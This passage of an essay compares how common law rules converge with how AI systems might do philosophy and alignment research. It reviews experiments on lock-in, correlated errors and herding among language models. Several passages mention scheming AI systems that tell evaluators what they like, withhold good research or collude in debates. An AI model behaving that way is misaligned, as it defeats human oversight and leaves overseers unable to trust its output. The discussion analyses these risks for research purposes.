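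Courts in states with more experience used idiosyncratic exceptions less often. Those in the five busiest states used them in 14 of 213 disputes (7%), compared with 43 of 248 (17%) in all the other states together. A state's first ten decisions were also more likely to contain such exceptions than its later ones. If the middle view is right, this is modest support for the idea that repeated litigation improves a rule. But courts in experienced states didn't stop using these exceptions. About three-quarters of the decisions that used them after 1997 came from states with at least ten cases.

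"The Evolution of a Legal Rule" concludes that the law failed to converge mainly because courts kept distinguishing earlier cases. This doesn't contradict the Cardozo theorem, which predicts only that the law improves on average. But the theorem assumes that the facts judges add are relevant, and it is hard to see what relevant fact separates a leaking window in Colorado from one in Utah.

### How far one rule can carry the argument

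The economic loss rule lies on the border between contract and tort, where scholars disagree about what is efficient. "The Evolution of a Legal Rule" acknowledges that courts would probably agree sooner on a less controversial rule, and argues that the interesting question is whether they can settle rules that people do disagree about. That is fair, but it means the result provides little evidence about less controversial rules, such as the duty to drive carefully.

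They also expected the pressure toward efficiency to be weaker outside commercial fields like construction. The selective litigation models suggest nearly the opposite, because people have little reason to fight a rule they can contract around. In all but 11 of the 461 disputes, the plaintiff had a contract with the defendant or could have made one. The study is strong evidence against Posner's broad claim about commercial law but a weaker test of Rubin and Priest's mechanism.

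Some of the trends rest on few decisions. Courts used idiosyncratic exceptions only 57 times in 35 years, and the rise after 1995 is not quite statistically significant at the 5% level. Adding 61 cases in which a court accepted such an exception but found that the facts didn't fit it makes the rise significant, but then the earlier decline no longer is. Splitting the data at about the point where the curve turns also tends to make the trend on each side look stronger than it is.

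The search missed many cases from the 1970s and 1980s because the opinions did not use the term "economic loss." Plaintiffs probably won more of those cases, so the early movement toward the rule may have been stronger than the figures show.

Selection can still distort the trends, even though each opinion states its rule accurately. Suppose that in some period 90 appeals come from states where the law is settled, and all of them apply the rule. Another 10 come from unsettled states, and half of those use an exception, so exceptions make up 5% of the total. Later, lawyers in the settled states become discouraged and bring only 30 appeals. If nothing else changes, the share of exceptions rises to about 13%, although no court has changed its mind. The paper considers recording each state's law year by year, which would have avoided this problem, but rejects the idea because a single odd decision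 could misrepresent a whole state. The changing mix of states can't be the whole explanation, because exceptions also increased within Florida, Illinois and New York.

On the broad view, Colorado and Utah might both be right because of some detail that neither court mentioned. Counting decisions can't rule that out. The paper's best evidence against it comes from dissents. At least one judge dissented in 19% of the cases that used an idiosyncratic exception, compared with 9% of those that used a recognised one. The dissenting judges had heard the same argument and knew the details that a researcher can't see, and they still thought the exception was wrong. This makes the broad view less plausible, though only 21 cases used an idiosyncratic exception, and a judge may dissent for reasons unrelated to efficiency.

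The study also didn't measure what any version of the rule costs owners and builders. It is good evidence that the law neither settled nor became uniform across the country, but concluding that the law became worse on average requires assuming that the strict or middle view is correct.

### A reward for a lost dog

In 2017, Niblett reached a more favourable conclusion about another rule by working out its effects instead of counting decisions. In most common law countries, someone who returns a lost dog can claim an advertised reward only if she knew about it, while in Germany and other countries with civil codes she can claim it even if she didn't.

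These figures are invented but follow his reasoning. A neighbour has a 20% chance of finding the dog by luck and a 60% chance if she spends 40 on a search. The search is worthwhile if the dog is worth at least 100 to its owner, because it raises the chance of finding the dog by 40 percentage points, and 40% of 100 is 40. In this example, she learns of the reward only if she goes looking.

Under the German rule, she gets the reward even if she finds the dog by luck. The owner has to offer 100 to get her to search, because searching adds only 40 percentage points to her chance of collecting it. He then expects to pay 60. Under the common law rule, she collects nothing unless she searches, so a reward of about 67 is enough, and he expects to pay 40. If the dog is worth 120, a search adds 48 to his expected benefit. He will therefore offer a reward under the common law rule but not under the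 German one, even though the search is worth more than it costs.

The common law does better here, as Posner would have predicted. But the result depends on casual finders not knowing about the reward. A neighbour who reads the poster and then happens to meet the dog can claim the money under both rules. The comparison is also only between two existing rules, so it can't show that the common law has found the best one. It also doesn't show that litigation or judges' aims produced the rule.

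### An attempt to write the rule down

The American Law Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Since the 1930s it has published restatements, which set out judge-made law as a series of short rules. Courts don't have to follow them but often do. Ward Farnsworth, a law professor, led the institute's work on economic loss. In *The Economic Loss Rule* (2016), he explains how the law had become so confused.

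Courts had long refused several kinds of claim for lost money. A buyer couldn't sue in tort over a toaster that didn't toast, nor could a customer whose contractor finished late. A restaurant couldn't sue the truck driver who destroyed the bridge its customers used. Courts refused the first two claims because the parties could deal with the risk by contract, and the third because they feared that one accident would lead to endless claims.

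Many courts then combined these results into a general rule that nobody can recover in tort for purely economic loss caused by carelessness. The phrase "economic loss rule" or "economic loss doctrine" appeared in fewer than thirty American cases before 1985 and in more than 5,000 over the next thirty years. Taken literally, the rule would have stopped clients from suing careless lawyers, which they had always been able to do. Courts had to add exceptions, which differed from state to state.

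This suggests another reading of the U-shaped trend. Courts may have adopted a rule that was too broad and then corrected it as its effects became clear. The best example is Florida, whose highest court confined the rule to defective products in 2013. Farnsworth cites the case when he discusses states that came to regret stating the rule so aggressively. If he is right, some of the increase in exceptions was an improvement. But this reading doesn't explain why neighbouring states corrected the same mistake in opposite ways.

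The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2020) has a much narrower rule in its volume on economic harm. People can't sue each other in tort for purely economic loss caused by carelessness in negotiating or performing their contract. If a seller carelessly assures a buyer that a house's septic system works, and it doesn't, the buyer must rely on the contract. This is true even if the contract's deadline for complaints has passed, because otherwise the deadline would have no effect. The main exception lets clients sue professionals such as lawyers and accountants. When the parties have no contract, the plaintiff needs a specific reason why the defendant owed her a duty. It is often enough that he invited her to rely on his work and she reasonably did.

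The restatement's narrow rule differs from the middle view that Niblett and colleagues used as a benchmark. In 288 of their 461 disputes, the parties had no express written contract. The restatement's rule wouldn't apply to many of those, although the plaintiff might lose for another reason. The 1999 Florida decision about the engineer, which they treated as a departure, looks much like the restatement's exception for professionals. Some of the decisions they counted as moving away from an efficient rule may therefore have been moving toward a different efficient rule. But the restatement's drafters also wanted a rule that lawyers could explain in five minutes, so their choice doesn't establish which rule is efficient.

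Some disagreements have survived the drafting. If an architect's careless plans make a building more expensive to construct, most states let the builder sue the architect, but some, including Washington, leave builders to protect themselves by contract. Farnsworth thinks either approach can work if both sides have good lawyers. He prefers to allow the claim because a small craftsman may not realise that he needs a contract with the architect.

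Courts have started to use the new restatement. The American Law Institute's *California Supreme Court Looks to Restatement 3rd Torts* (2022) reports that California's highest court consulted it in a case about whether a mortgage company owed a borrower a duty of care. According to The ALI Adviser, a lower California court relied on the restatement's definition later that year to let car buyers sue Nissan for fraudulently persuading them to buy. Judges are reading the restatement, then, but these cases don't show that the states now agree. Even if the states do come to agree, much of the credit will belong to a committee that compared their decisions and offered them all the same wording. Litigation gave the committee its material, but selective litigation was supposed to make the law converge without anyone surveying the decisions.

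The sample of 461 disputes ends in 2005, too early to show whether the restatement has had any such effect. Most of the economic research that cites Niblett and colleagues is further theory, and their count is still the main direct test of convergence in that literature. Software that classifies court opinions could now extend the count to many more rules and states, but researchers would still have to decide which disputes are similar enough that courts should decide them the same way.

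## 2019 to 2026: what would play the part of litigation when AI systems do philosophy

Some academic philosophers already use AI systems in their research. In Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026), the philosopher Dan Kaufman writes that a significant number of his colleagues sympathise with sceptics like him. Clay and Ontiveros, by contrast, think AI could affect philosophy as much as the invention of writing did, as they write in *Metaphilosophy*.

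A philosopher who uses AI as an assistant can throw away any argument she doesn't believe. People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, have a more ambitious plan, which is to have AI do much of their research. They fear that AI systems will become far more capable than humans before a small number of human researchers can work out how to make them safe. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) defines the goal as AI systems that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes one version of the plan, which starts with AI agents that write code, run experiments and design tests. People first have to confirm that these agents aren't scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective.

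Alignment research is partly philosophical. Researchers have to decide what it means for a machine to have a goal, and whether the evidence about a system amounts to a good argument that it is safe. AI systems may also need to do philosophy. In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith says they will face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them.

### Checking the answers

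Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge the results. The easiest results to judge are improvements in a single measurable number, such as how accurately a language model predicts internet text. Most science has no such number, but researchers can run experiments and compare the results with each theory's predictions. He groups mathematics with science because people are good at checking proofs even without software.

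In what he calls conceptual research, people can check a claim only by thinking and arguing about it. His examples include philosophy and predictions about the distant future. The category depends on what checks are available, so it excludes Einstein's theory of relativity, a great conceptual advance whose predictions astronomers could test.

Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice, shows how little an experiment may settle. You can take a closed box alone, or take it along with an open box that holds 1,000. A very reliable predictor has put 1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box get 990,000 on average, and people who take both get 11,000. But the money is already in the closed box or it isn't, so taking both always gives you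 1,000 more than taking only the closed one. We could run the game a million times without ending the argument, because people who favour taking both boxes already accept that the others will end up richer. They reply that the predictor rewards irrational choices.

Much alignment research is easier to check than philosophy. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure computer code and found that the models became notably misaligned. Anyone who doubts an explanation of that result can test its other predictions with a new experiment, often within days. Carlsmith therefore expects AI systems to take over experimental alignment research more easily than conceptual research. He doesn't deny that philosophy has made progress, but he thinks philosophers' disagreements are much more persistent than scientists'.

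A reader's comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that companies can ultimately judge whether their AI has become more capable by the revenue it earns, but can judge alignment only by human opinion, which may be wrong. This resembles Christainsen's complaint about courts. A company that loses customers when its AI can't do useful work may lose nothing for years by relying on a bad philosophical argument.

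People can also judge research by who produced it and how. A reader who can't follow a physics textbook may still trust it because reputable professors wrote it and reviewers checked it. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because few people could invent such a story. If the suspect were far more intelligent than the detective, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Research by AI systems raises a similar problem, because an AI system may have learned to produce whatever its evaluators like, whereas we usually have good reason to think that a human colleague is trying to get the right answer.

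He proposes using AI systems for the experimental work first, and having them test ways of judging everything else. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether people who can't spot them unaided can do so with AI help. They could also train a system on data that excludes recent results in string theory, then see whether physicists from other fields can use it to reproduce those results.

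Tests with planted mistakes would measure how well a method of checking works, which nobody has measured for appeal courts. But researchers can plant only mistakes they already recognize. A method that catches those may still miss an error that every philosopher of the period shares, which was also the gap in Cardozo's argument about judges.

### A process that doesn't show when it has finished

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, had been worrying about this since well before language models could write a passable essay. Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, starts from the claim that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. He lists five ways in which people and AI might manage it:

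1. People solve the important problems first and build the answers into AI.
2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and build that understanding into AI. He calls this solving metaphilosophy.
3. AI systems learn to do philosophy from humans, or simulate humans doing it.
4. Everyone agrees to halt technological progress for thousands or even millions of years while people think.
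5. AI systems stay under their users' control, and enough users care about philosophy that people eventually solve the problems.

Dai thinks something would probably go wrong on each of these routes, for example because of competition between developers or a failure to coordinate. One commenter, Shmi, called this an argument from lack of imagination. Dai replied that if people keep looking for a solution and find only difficult ones, that is some evidence that the problem is hard.

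In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, which he posted the same month, he explains why philosophy may be much harder to finish than mathematics. A proof can end a mathematical dispute, perhaps after another round or two of finding and fixing flaws, but there may be no number of rounds that is always enough to settle a philosophical one. He compares philosophy to a theoretical computer, described by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can change its earlier answers. The computer solves a problem if it eventually stops making changes and its last answer is correct. It never signals that it has stopped, so a person reading the current answer can't tell whether it is final or correct.

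AI-driven philosophical inquiry could reach the best answer without anyone knowing that it had. It could also look finished when it wasn't, as the economic loss rule did in the mid-1990s.

One shortcut is to train an AI system on what philosophers have written. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and gradually changing how one does both. A system might learn from examples to evaluate arguments fairly well, and a computer could then search for the arguments that score best. But there are few examples of how people come up with new ideas, and we can observe little of how a philosopher's way of thinking changes. Dai argues that we can't be confident of avoiding a bad outcome if we leave these parts out, but doesn't claim that one is inevitable.

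Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, was more hopeful and thought the fifth route might work. If a system stays under the control of careful people, they and the system can study metaphilosophy together, and it can put off any question that might mislead them until they know more. Dai answered that solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so a system that is bad at philosophy won't be much help. He also expected companies to spend far more on technical ability, because customers pay for it. Shah suspected that AI might narrow the gap, since humans are only just capable of philosophy, which leaves more room for improvement, but he called his intuitions "extremely fragile and probably wrong".

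Which of them is right depends largely on whether a mediocre AI philosopher can recognise a better way of doing philosophy. If it can, each improvement helps it find the next, as Shah hopes. Otherwise, more thinking may only produce more sophisticated versions of the same mistakes.

### Courts and AI systems, part by part

The common law has procedures for raising a question, deciding it and raising it again. AI systems doing philosophy would need substitutes for these.

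| | Common law | Philosophy done by AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a case | A dispute between two parties over something that happened | An objection, a thought experiment or a practical decision that puts a conclusion in doubt |
| Who brings the challenge | Usually someone who would gain from a different result | A researcher, a system with instructions to object, or nobody |
| Who decides | A judge, whom a higher court can reverse | Human philosophers, or AI systems that they or earlier systems have approved |
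| What is binding | The rulings of higher courts | Nothing formally, though later systems may learn earlier conclusions in training |
| What reopens a question | A new dispute before a court that can distinguish or overrule | A new argument or a new system, if someone decides to look |

The nearest thing to a trial is debate, one of several methods Carlsmith lists for helping people judge work they can't evaluate alone. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Researchers can test debate on questions with known answers by having one system defend the true answer and the other a false one, then checking whether a judge who didn't know the answer picks the true one. If Dai is right about philosophy, no fixed length of debate will be enough for every question. Courts avoid this problem because they have to decide who pays for a loss, so they end the argument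 and rule even if the lawyers have more to say.

A trial also relies on each side wanting to expose the other's errors. If both AI systems in a debate are scheming toward the same end, neither may have a reason to do so. A plaintiff and defendant can collude too, but when both want the same money, a court can usually assume they aren't colluding. Carlsmith warns that scheming systems could also withhold good research that they are able to produce.

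Philosophy has no equivalent of *stare decisis* to stop AI systems from reopening questions, but conclusions could become binding in a less visible way. If the writings of one generation of systems help to train the next, the later systems may start from the earlier conclusions. A judge who follows a precedent cites it, so a later judge can read the case and see how much thought went into it. A system that has absorbed a conclusion in training may give fresh reasons for it, without any sign of where it came from. Talley argues that written opinions protect courts against cascades, but this wouldn't apply to conclusions passed on through training unless developers kept a record of them.

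### Errors that cost nobody who can complain

Rubin and Priest thought that bad rules would end up in court more often because they cost people money. The farmers beside the railway knew they were losing 100 a year, even without a theory of efficiency. A philosophical mistake often has no such victim. Someone who gives the wrong answer to Newcomb's problem in a seminar loses nothing, because the predictor and the boxes are hypothetical.

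Other mistakes have victims who can't object. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* mentions the question of whether insects matter morally. If they do and people decide that they don't, insects are harmed. If they don't and people decide that they do, farmers will bear much of the cost, and farmers can hire lawyers and write to newspapers. People in the distant future can't object either. Courts sometimes appoint a guardian to speak for a child, and developers could instruct an AI system to argue for those who can't argue for themselves. But somebody would have to decide in advance who deserves a guardian, which is part of deciding who matters morally.

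The formula for the long-run share of good rules can be used to estimate how much this matters, although economists built it for courts and applying it to philosophy is an untested inference. Here q is the chance that a reviewer who hears a challenge ends up with the true conclusion. If people challenge true and false conclusions equally often, the challenge rates cancel out and the long-run share of true conclusions is q. Selection then contributes nothing, and if reviewers are right 70% of the time, 70% of the conclusions will eventually be true. To reach 95% with the same reviewers, people would have to challenge false conclusions about eight times as often as true ones.

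Unequal challenges can also make the accepted view less accurate. Suppose that in each period there is a 20% chance that people challenge the view that insects matter, because it is inconvenient, and only a 5% chance that they challenge the opposite view. Reviewers are again right 70% of the time. If insects don't matter, the accepted view will be correct about 90% of the time. If they do matter, it will be correct only about 37% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. The reviewers are equally accurate in both cases, so the difference arises only because people challenge the inconvenient view more often.

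Forethought, a research group that studies how AI may change the long-run future, raised a related worry in its podcast that people may reject an AI system's moral conclusions because they look strange, and so lock in something mediocre. In the formula, that means challenging strange conclusions more often, whether or not they are true. Most people in 1700 would have found many modern moral views strange, so an evaluator who treats strangeness as a sign of error will sometimes reject moral progress.

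The formula assumes that each review is independent and equally likely to succeed, which is probably too generous to AI systems. If one model reviews every challenge and makes the same mistake each time, a false conclusion can survive any number of challenges.

### Proposals that borrow from case law

Several researchers have suggested that AI developers should learn from how courts use cases. These researchers mostly want AI systems to behave acceptably, but some of their methods could also help find philosophical truths.

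*Case Repositories* (2023) describes the most concrete procedure. Developers often give an AI system a list of written principles, sometimes called a constitution, but general principles leave a lot of room for interpretation. The paper adds a collection of precedents that show how a community's values apply to particular situations. Experts, members of the public and language models help assemble it. OpenAI funded the project through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme, and the paper describes the work as an early attempt.

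Such a collection of cases records what a community already believes. This is reasonable if the aim is to make an AI system act in ways people accept, but the community may be wrong. If the London public had assembled a collection in 1744, it might well have required every witness to swear on the Gospels. Omychund could get that rule changed because he had a lawsuit to win, and a collection of cases doesn't by itself include anyone with a similar reason to challenge a rule.

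The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo develops the comparison with law in more detail in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024). He draws on legal theories in which a democratic authority makes general rules and courts give them content by applying them. People who disagree about values can still converge on what a rule means in practice. Courts may wait decades for a suitable dispute, so he suggests using AI to create the cases. But the convergence he describes is agreement, and courts can agree on a rule even when a better one is available, as in the example of the ten states and their barges.

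Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues more broadly that the study of how judges should decide cases and the study of how to align AI have the same basic structure. Both try to shape the decisions of powerful actors in situations nobody can foresee, by writing and interpreting language. Murray made much the same point about statutes in 1744 when he said they can seldom provide for every case. The comparison suggests where AI developers might look for ideas, but it doesn't test whether AI systems reach better answers when they reason from cases.

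*Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (2026) proposes using existing law directly to "coach" AI systems. It argues that statutes and court decisions already contain well-developed ways to get people to behave well toward one another, in a form machines can learn from. One advantage is that judges wrote these decisions about real disputes between people with something to lose. But a system that learned from them would also learn the law's mistakes, perhaps including Maryland's rule of contributory negligence.

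A large group of lawyers and computer scientists wrote *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Gillian Hadfield, had doubted in 1992 that courts could reliably find efficient rules. According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), the group explores how the rules, principles and methods of law could help with alignment. This is mainly a programme for future work, and putting it into practice would require experiments, technical changes to AI systems, and new institutions.

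Hadfield objected that judges never see the people who obey a rule and stay out of court. An AI developer can generate cases in which everyone follows the rule and nothing goes wrong, as well as cases of conflict. That would remove one source of bias that affects courts, although the cases would still be limited to what the system can invent.

### The case for optimism

The most detailed case for optimism is *Can AI do philosophy?*, by a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog and was a visiting scholar at Forethought. He gives about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. He thinks such systems will likely at least get closer to the truth than humans do.

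One of his arguments is that humans already know things they can't verify, such as that the universe didn't come into existence five minutes ago, complete with fossils and false memories. Evolution didn't select our ancestors for believing this. It gave them general intelligence, and some philosophical ability came with it. Developers who aim directly at philosophical ability should be able to do better. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that unverifiable questions have no knowable answers. It helps less with questions that divide philosophers, and his own list of things he knows includes a disputed answer to a puzzle about probability.

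Another reason for hope is the Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson's view, explained in *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, that philosophy is a science much like others, closer to mathematics than to physics. If he is right, whatever makes AI systems good at science may also make them good at philosophy. But even if the systems became good at philosophy, people would still lack anything like a proof to check whether they had succeeded.

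AI systems would also have a practical advantage over courts, because lawsuits are expensive and objections to an argument cost very little to produce. Philosophy needs few physical experiments, so Bentham's Bulldog expects it to advance faster than fields that have to wait for laboratory results.

Making objections easier to produce raises the long-run share of true conclusions only if it does more than speed up the process. It could do so if the objections count against false conclusions more often than true ones. For example, one view holds that the best population is the one with the highest average happiness. Suppose ten people are in agony, each at −100 on some scale of welfare, and we add ten more at −90. The average rises from −100 to −95, so the view implies that creating ten more people in agony makes things better. Most philosophers regard this as a strong objection. An AI system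 could search for thousands of such cases against every theory, and false theories should be harder to defend against them than true ones. This would be the closest philosophical equivalent of selective litigation, with conflict between beliefs taking the place of financial loss.

It depends on our reactions to the cases being reliable. The rival view, that the best population has the most total happiness, implies that an enormous number of barely worthwhile lives is better than a smaller number of wonderful ones, which many people also find absurd. At least one of these reactions might be mistaken, and we can't find out which by searching for cases that people dislike.

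Making reviews easier to get could also raise q, because a philosopher can count all of them, whereas a court's new ruling usually replaces the old one. With equal challenge rates, replacing one reviewer who is right 70% of the time with a majority of eleven independent ones would raise the long-run share of true conclusions from 70% to about 92%. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because eleven copies of one model are nearly a single reviewer, and even models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

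Bentham's Bulldog describes two plans for getting better reviewers. In the first, which he calls an escalating ladder, human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, without marking them down for conclusions the graders disagree with. The best systems then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce, just as many readers can see that Derek Parfit was an excellent philosopher without being able to write his books.

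Dai disputes this. In the discussion of his 2023 post *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he says people often can't recognise good philosophy, citing the many professional philosophers who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Those philosophers would say the same about him. The ladder might still produce systems that argue very well, but if graders ignore conclusions, an excellent defender of each answer could reach the top. Bentham's Bulldog admits that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers and never agree.

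In the second plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, developers would train many AI systems with different approaches to reasoning. One might give great weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to the simplicity of theories. The developers would then put the philosophical questions to the systems that did best on questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics and forecasting. This is the most promising of the proposals, because it brings in an outside check that neither courts nor philosophers have had. But, as Bentham's Bulldog accepts, the best way to reason about checkable questions may not be the best way to reason about the others. Two systems that start from opposite views about whether insects matter could forecast elections equally well, so their forecasts wouldn't show which view was right.

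He suggests trusting answers that very different systems agree on. If the systems reasoned separately, their agreement would be better evidence than agreement between states that copied one another's rules.

AI systems doing philosophy also don't have to issue a final ruling. A court has to decide whether the barge's owner pays, and a mistaken decision binds other people. Philosophers can leave a question open, give each answer a probability, and change the probabilities when someone finds a new argument. This should make lock-in less likely, and many questions aren't urgent.

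Alignment research is an exception, because a developer who wants to release a powerful system has to decide whether the argument for its safety is good enough. Carlsmith points out that researchers can usually start again if a mistake in ordinary AI research ruins a training run, but they may not get another chance if there is a critical flaw in the argument that a system won't cause a catastrophe. In that case, the decision to release is like a court's final ruling, even if the philosophical question behind it stays open.

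## 2023 to 2026: experiments on whether AI systems correct early errors or repeat them

Experiments can partly answer whether AI systems would lock in early mistakes. Since 2023 researchers have given groups of language models the same questions and counted how often errors spread and how often the models corrected them. Researchers can count errors only if they know the right answers, so most of these experiments used school maths, general knowledge or logic puzzles. Any conclusions about philosophy have to be inferred from these results.

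### Opinions that come back as evidence

Developers train language models partly on what people write and which answers they prefer. People then ask the models for advice. If they treat the advice as independent evidence, they may be counting their own opinions twice. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) modelled this loop, simulated it, and looked for signs of it in records of real conversations.

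In the model, everyone is trying to estimate the same quantity, and each user gets a new, slightly inaccurate measurement of it in every round. The AI system combines all the users' current estimates and announces the result, which each user then combines with their own measurements. The users don't realise that the announced figure already includes their own estimates. The group settles on a false value if

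(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is the weight the AI system gives each user's estimate, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives the AI system's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other estimate as much as one's own. With 100 users, the group goes wrong if both weights are slightly above 0.1. If the product is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the truth.

Each pass through the loop counts the earliest measurements again, so they come to dominate the group's belief, much as the first draws did in the urn of precedents. New measurements keep arriving but carry too little weight to correct it. The result doesn't establish how far from the truth the group ends up, and it holds only if nobody notices the double counting. Qiu and colleagues add that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so a large N doesn't guarantee lock-in. It is also unclear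 how far fact-checking, or abilities that AI systems don't get from people, would counteract the loop.

The simulation used 100 copies of a small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, as users and another copy as an authority they consulted. The opinions came from a Reddit forum where people debate contested claims. One was that people would remember Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the Supreme Court justice, as a failure to her own ideals because she didn't retire after a cancer diagnosis. In each round, the authority read everyone's opinions and announced a summary, and the users revised their views. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two extreme positions, the users began in two camps with an average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, nearly all were close to 0.9. On each of the four topics, the group ended near one of the extremes.

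The authority had no information except the users' own opinions, so this is a clear case of a group persuading itself. But the researchers presented the authority as an expert, the users received no new evidence, and one model simulated every participant. The topics also have no agreed answers, so we can't tell whether the surviving opinions were mistakes.

The real conversations came from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. If the loop exists, variety should start to fall faster when a new version, trained on more recent human data, replaces an old one. The trend turned downward at all three replacements they could examine. They also followed the most active 1% of users individually. All six of their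 measures pointed to a loss of variety after replacements, but only two were statistically significant.

This isn't enough to establish the cause. A new version may also differ in ability, style or what it refuses to discuss, any of which could change what people ask about. Over the whole period, moral and political ideas became less varied in messages to GPT-4 but more varied in messages to the less capable GPT-3.5-turbo. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred and call for randomised experiments, perhaps using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies. Even a proven loss of variety wouldn't show that false beliefs had spread, since people also stop disagreeing when they learn something.

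### Many models, few independent opinions

Cardozo expected the errors of many judges to balance one another, which requires those errors to be reasonably independent. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that different language models' wrong answers were correlated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this correlation on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

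| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The chance figures assume that all wrong options are equally plausible, but usually some are more plausible than others, and people taking the same tests would probably favour those too. Some of the agreement therefore comes from the questions rather than the models. Still, averaging the models' answers does not cancel an error they share, whatever its cause.

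More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them on different designs. Some of this overlap may be harmless, because when an answer key is wrong, the best models lose marks for giving the same correct answer. But the models may also have learned the same misconceptions from much the same text.

Shared errors make a majority vote less accurate. In the earlier example, eleven reviewers were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, so the majority was right about 92% of the time. If all eleven instead share a mistaken belief on 15% of the questions, and their other errors are independent, the majority is right only about 84% of the time, even though each reviewer is still right 70% of the time. Adding more reviewers of the same kind can never raise that above 85%, because they would all get the same 15% of questions wrong.

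*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, although with fifteen models some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. Comparing the vote with the best model is a little unfair to voting, because nobody can identify the best model without first marking the answers, and philosophy has no answer key.

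Philosophers don't choose from a list of options, so we also need to know how similar models are when they write freely. The evidence on this is weaker. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, it reported that models' responses to a request for a metaphor about time fell into two groups. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined that example in several ways and did not find the two groups.

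They also objected that the earlier paper measured similarity by comparing answers to one request with answers to unrelated requests. Two essays about insects will resemble each other more than either resembles an essay about barges, whoever writes them. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute much of the similarity to shared topics, but not all of it, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

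### When models see one another's choices

Models can also lose their independence by copying. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published the classic experiment on copying among people, the Music Lab, in 2006. Participants chose among 48 unfamiliar songs in separate online "worlds". In most worlds, they could see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design for 168,480 simulated listeners, using 13 language models.

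Each listener picked four of 48 newly generated songs by title, read the lyrics, and decided which to recommend. For each model, the listeners in one world saw nobody else's recommendations. Those in sixteen other worlds saw the running totals, and in eight of those worlds the list also put the most popular songs first.

When the popular songs came first, the recommendations of the first 30 of 720 listeners predicted a song's later share better than the song's popularity in the independent world did, for all 13 models. People copied one another in the Music Lab too, but in 15 of its 16 worlds with visible totals, later choices moved back toward the songs that independent listeners preferred. Among the language models, later choices sometimes moved toward the independent listeners' preferences and sometimes away from them, and the average change was close to zero when the popular songs came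 first.

This is direct evidence that groups of AI systems can amplify an early accident and then fail to correct it, though a longer run might have corrected the results. No song was the right answer, so "correcting" here means only returning to what the model would have chosen alone. The comparison with people is less certain because people heard the songs while the models read lyrics, and each AI world contained copies of a single model.

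More capable models copied less. With the popular songs first, GPT-5 departed from its independent choices about as much as people did, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model, departed more than eight times as far. A position paper, *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), reports experiments on assessing applications in which small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while large ones agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none. These results don't show that large models copy more, because models that hold the same view from the start will agree without copying. Hashemi and colleagues knew what each model chose alone, so their result is better evidence about copying. Even so, their more capable models didn't reliably correct themselves.

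### Debates between models

The simulated listeners saw only totals, whereas lawyers and philosophers exchange reasons. In 2023 Yilun Du and colleagues had several language models answer a question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and answer again. According to *Minority Sentinel* (2026), this improved factual accuracy and reasoning. Later researchers asked whether the exchange itself helped, since simply taking a vote among several answers also improves accuracy.

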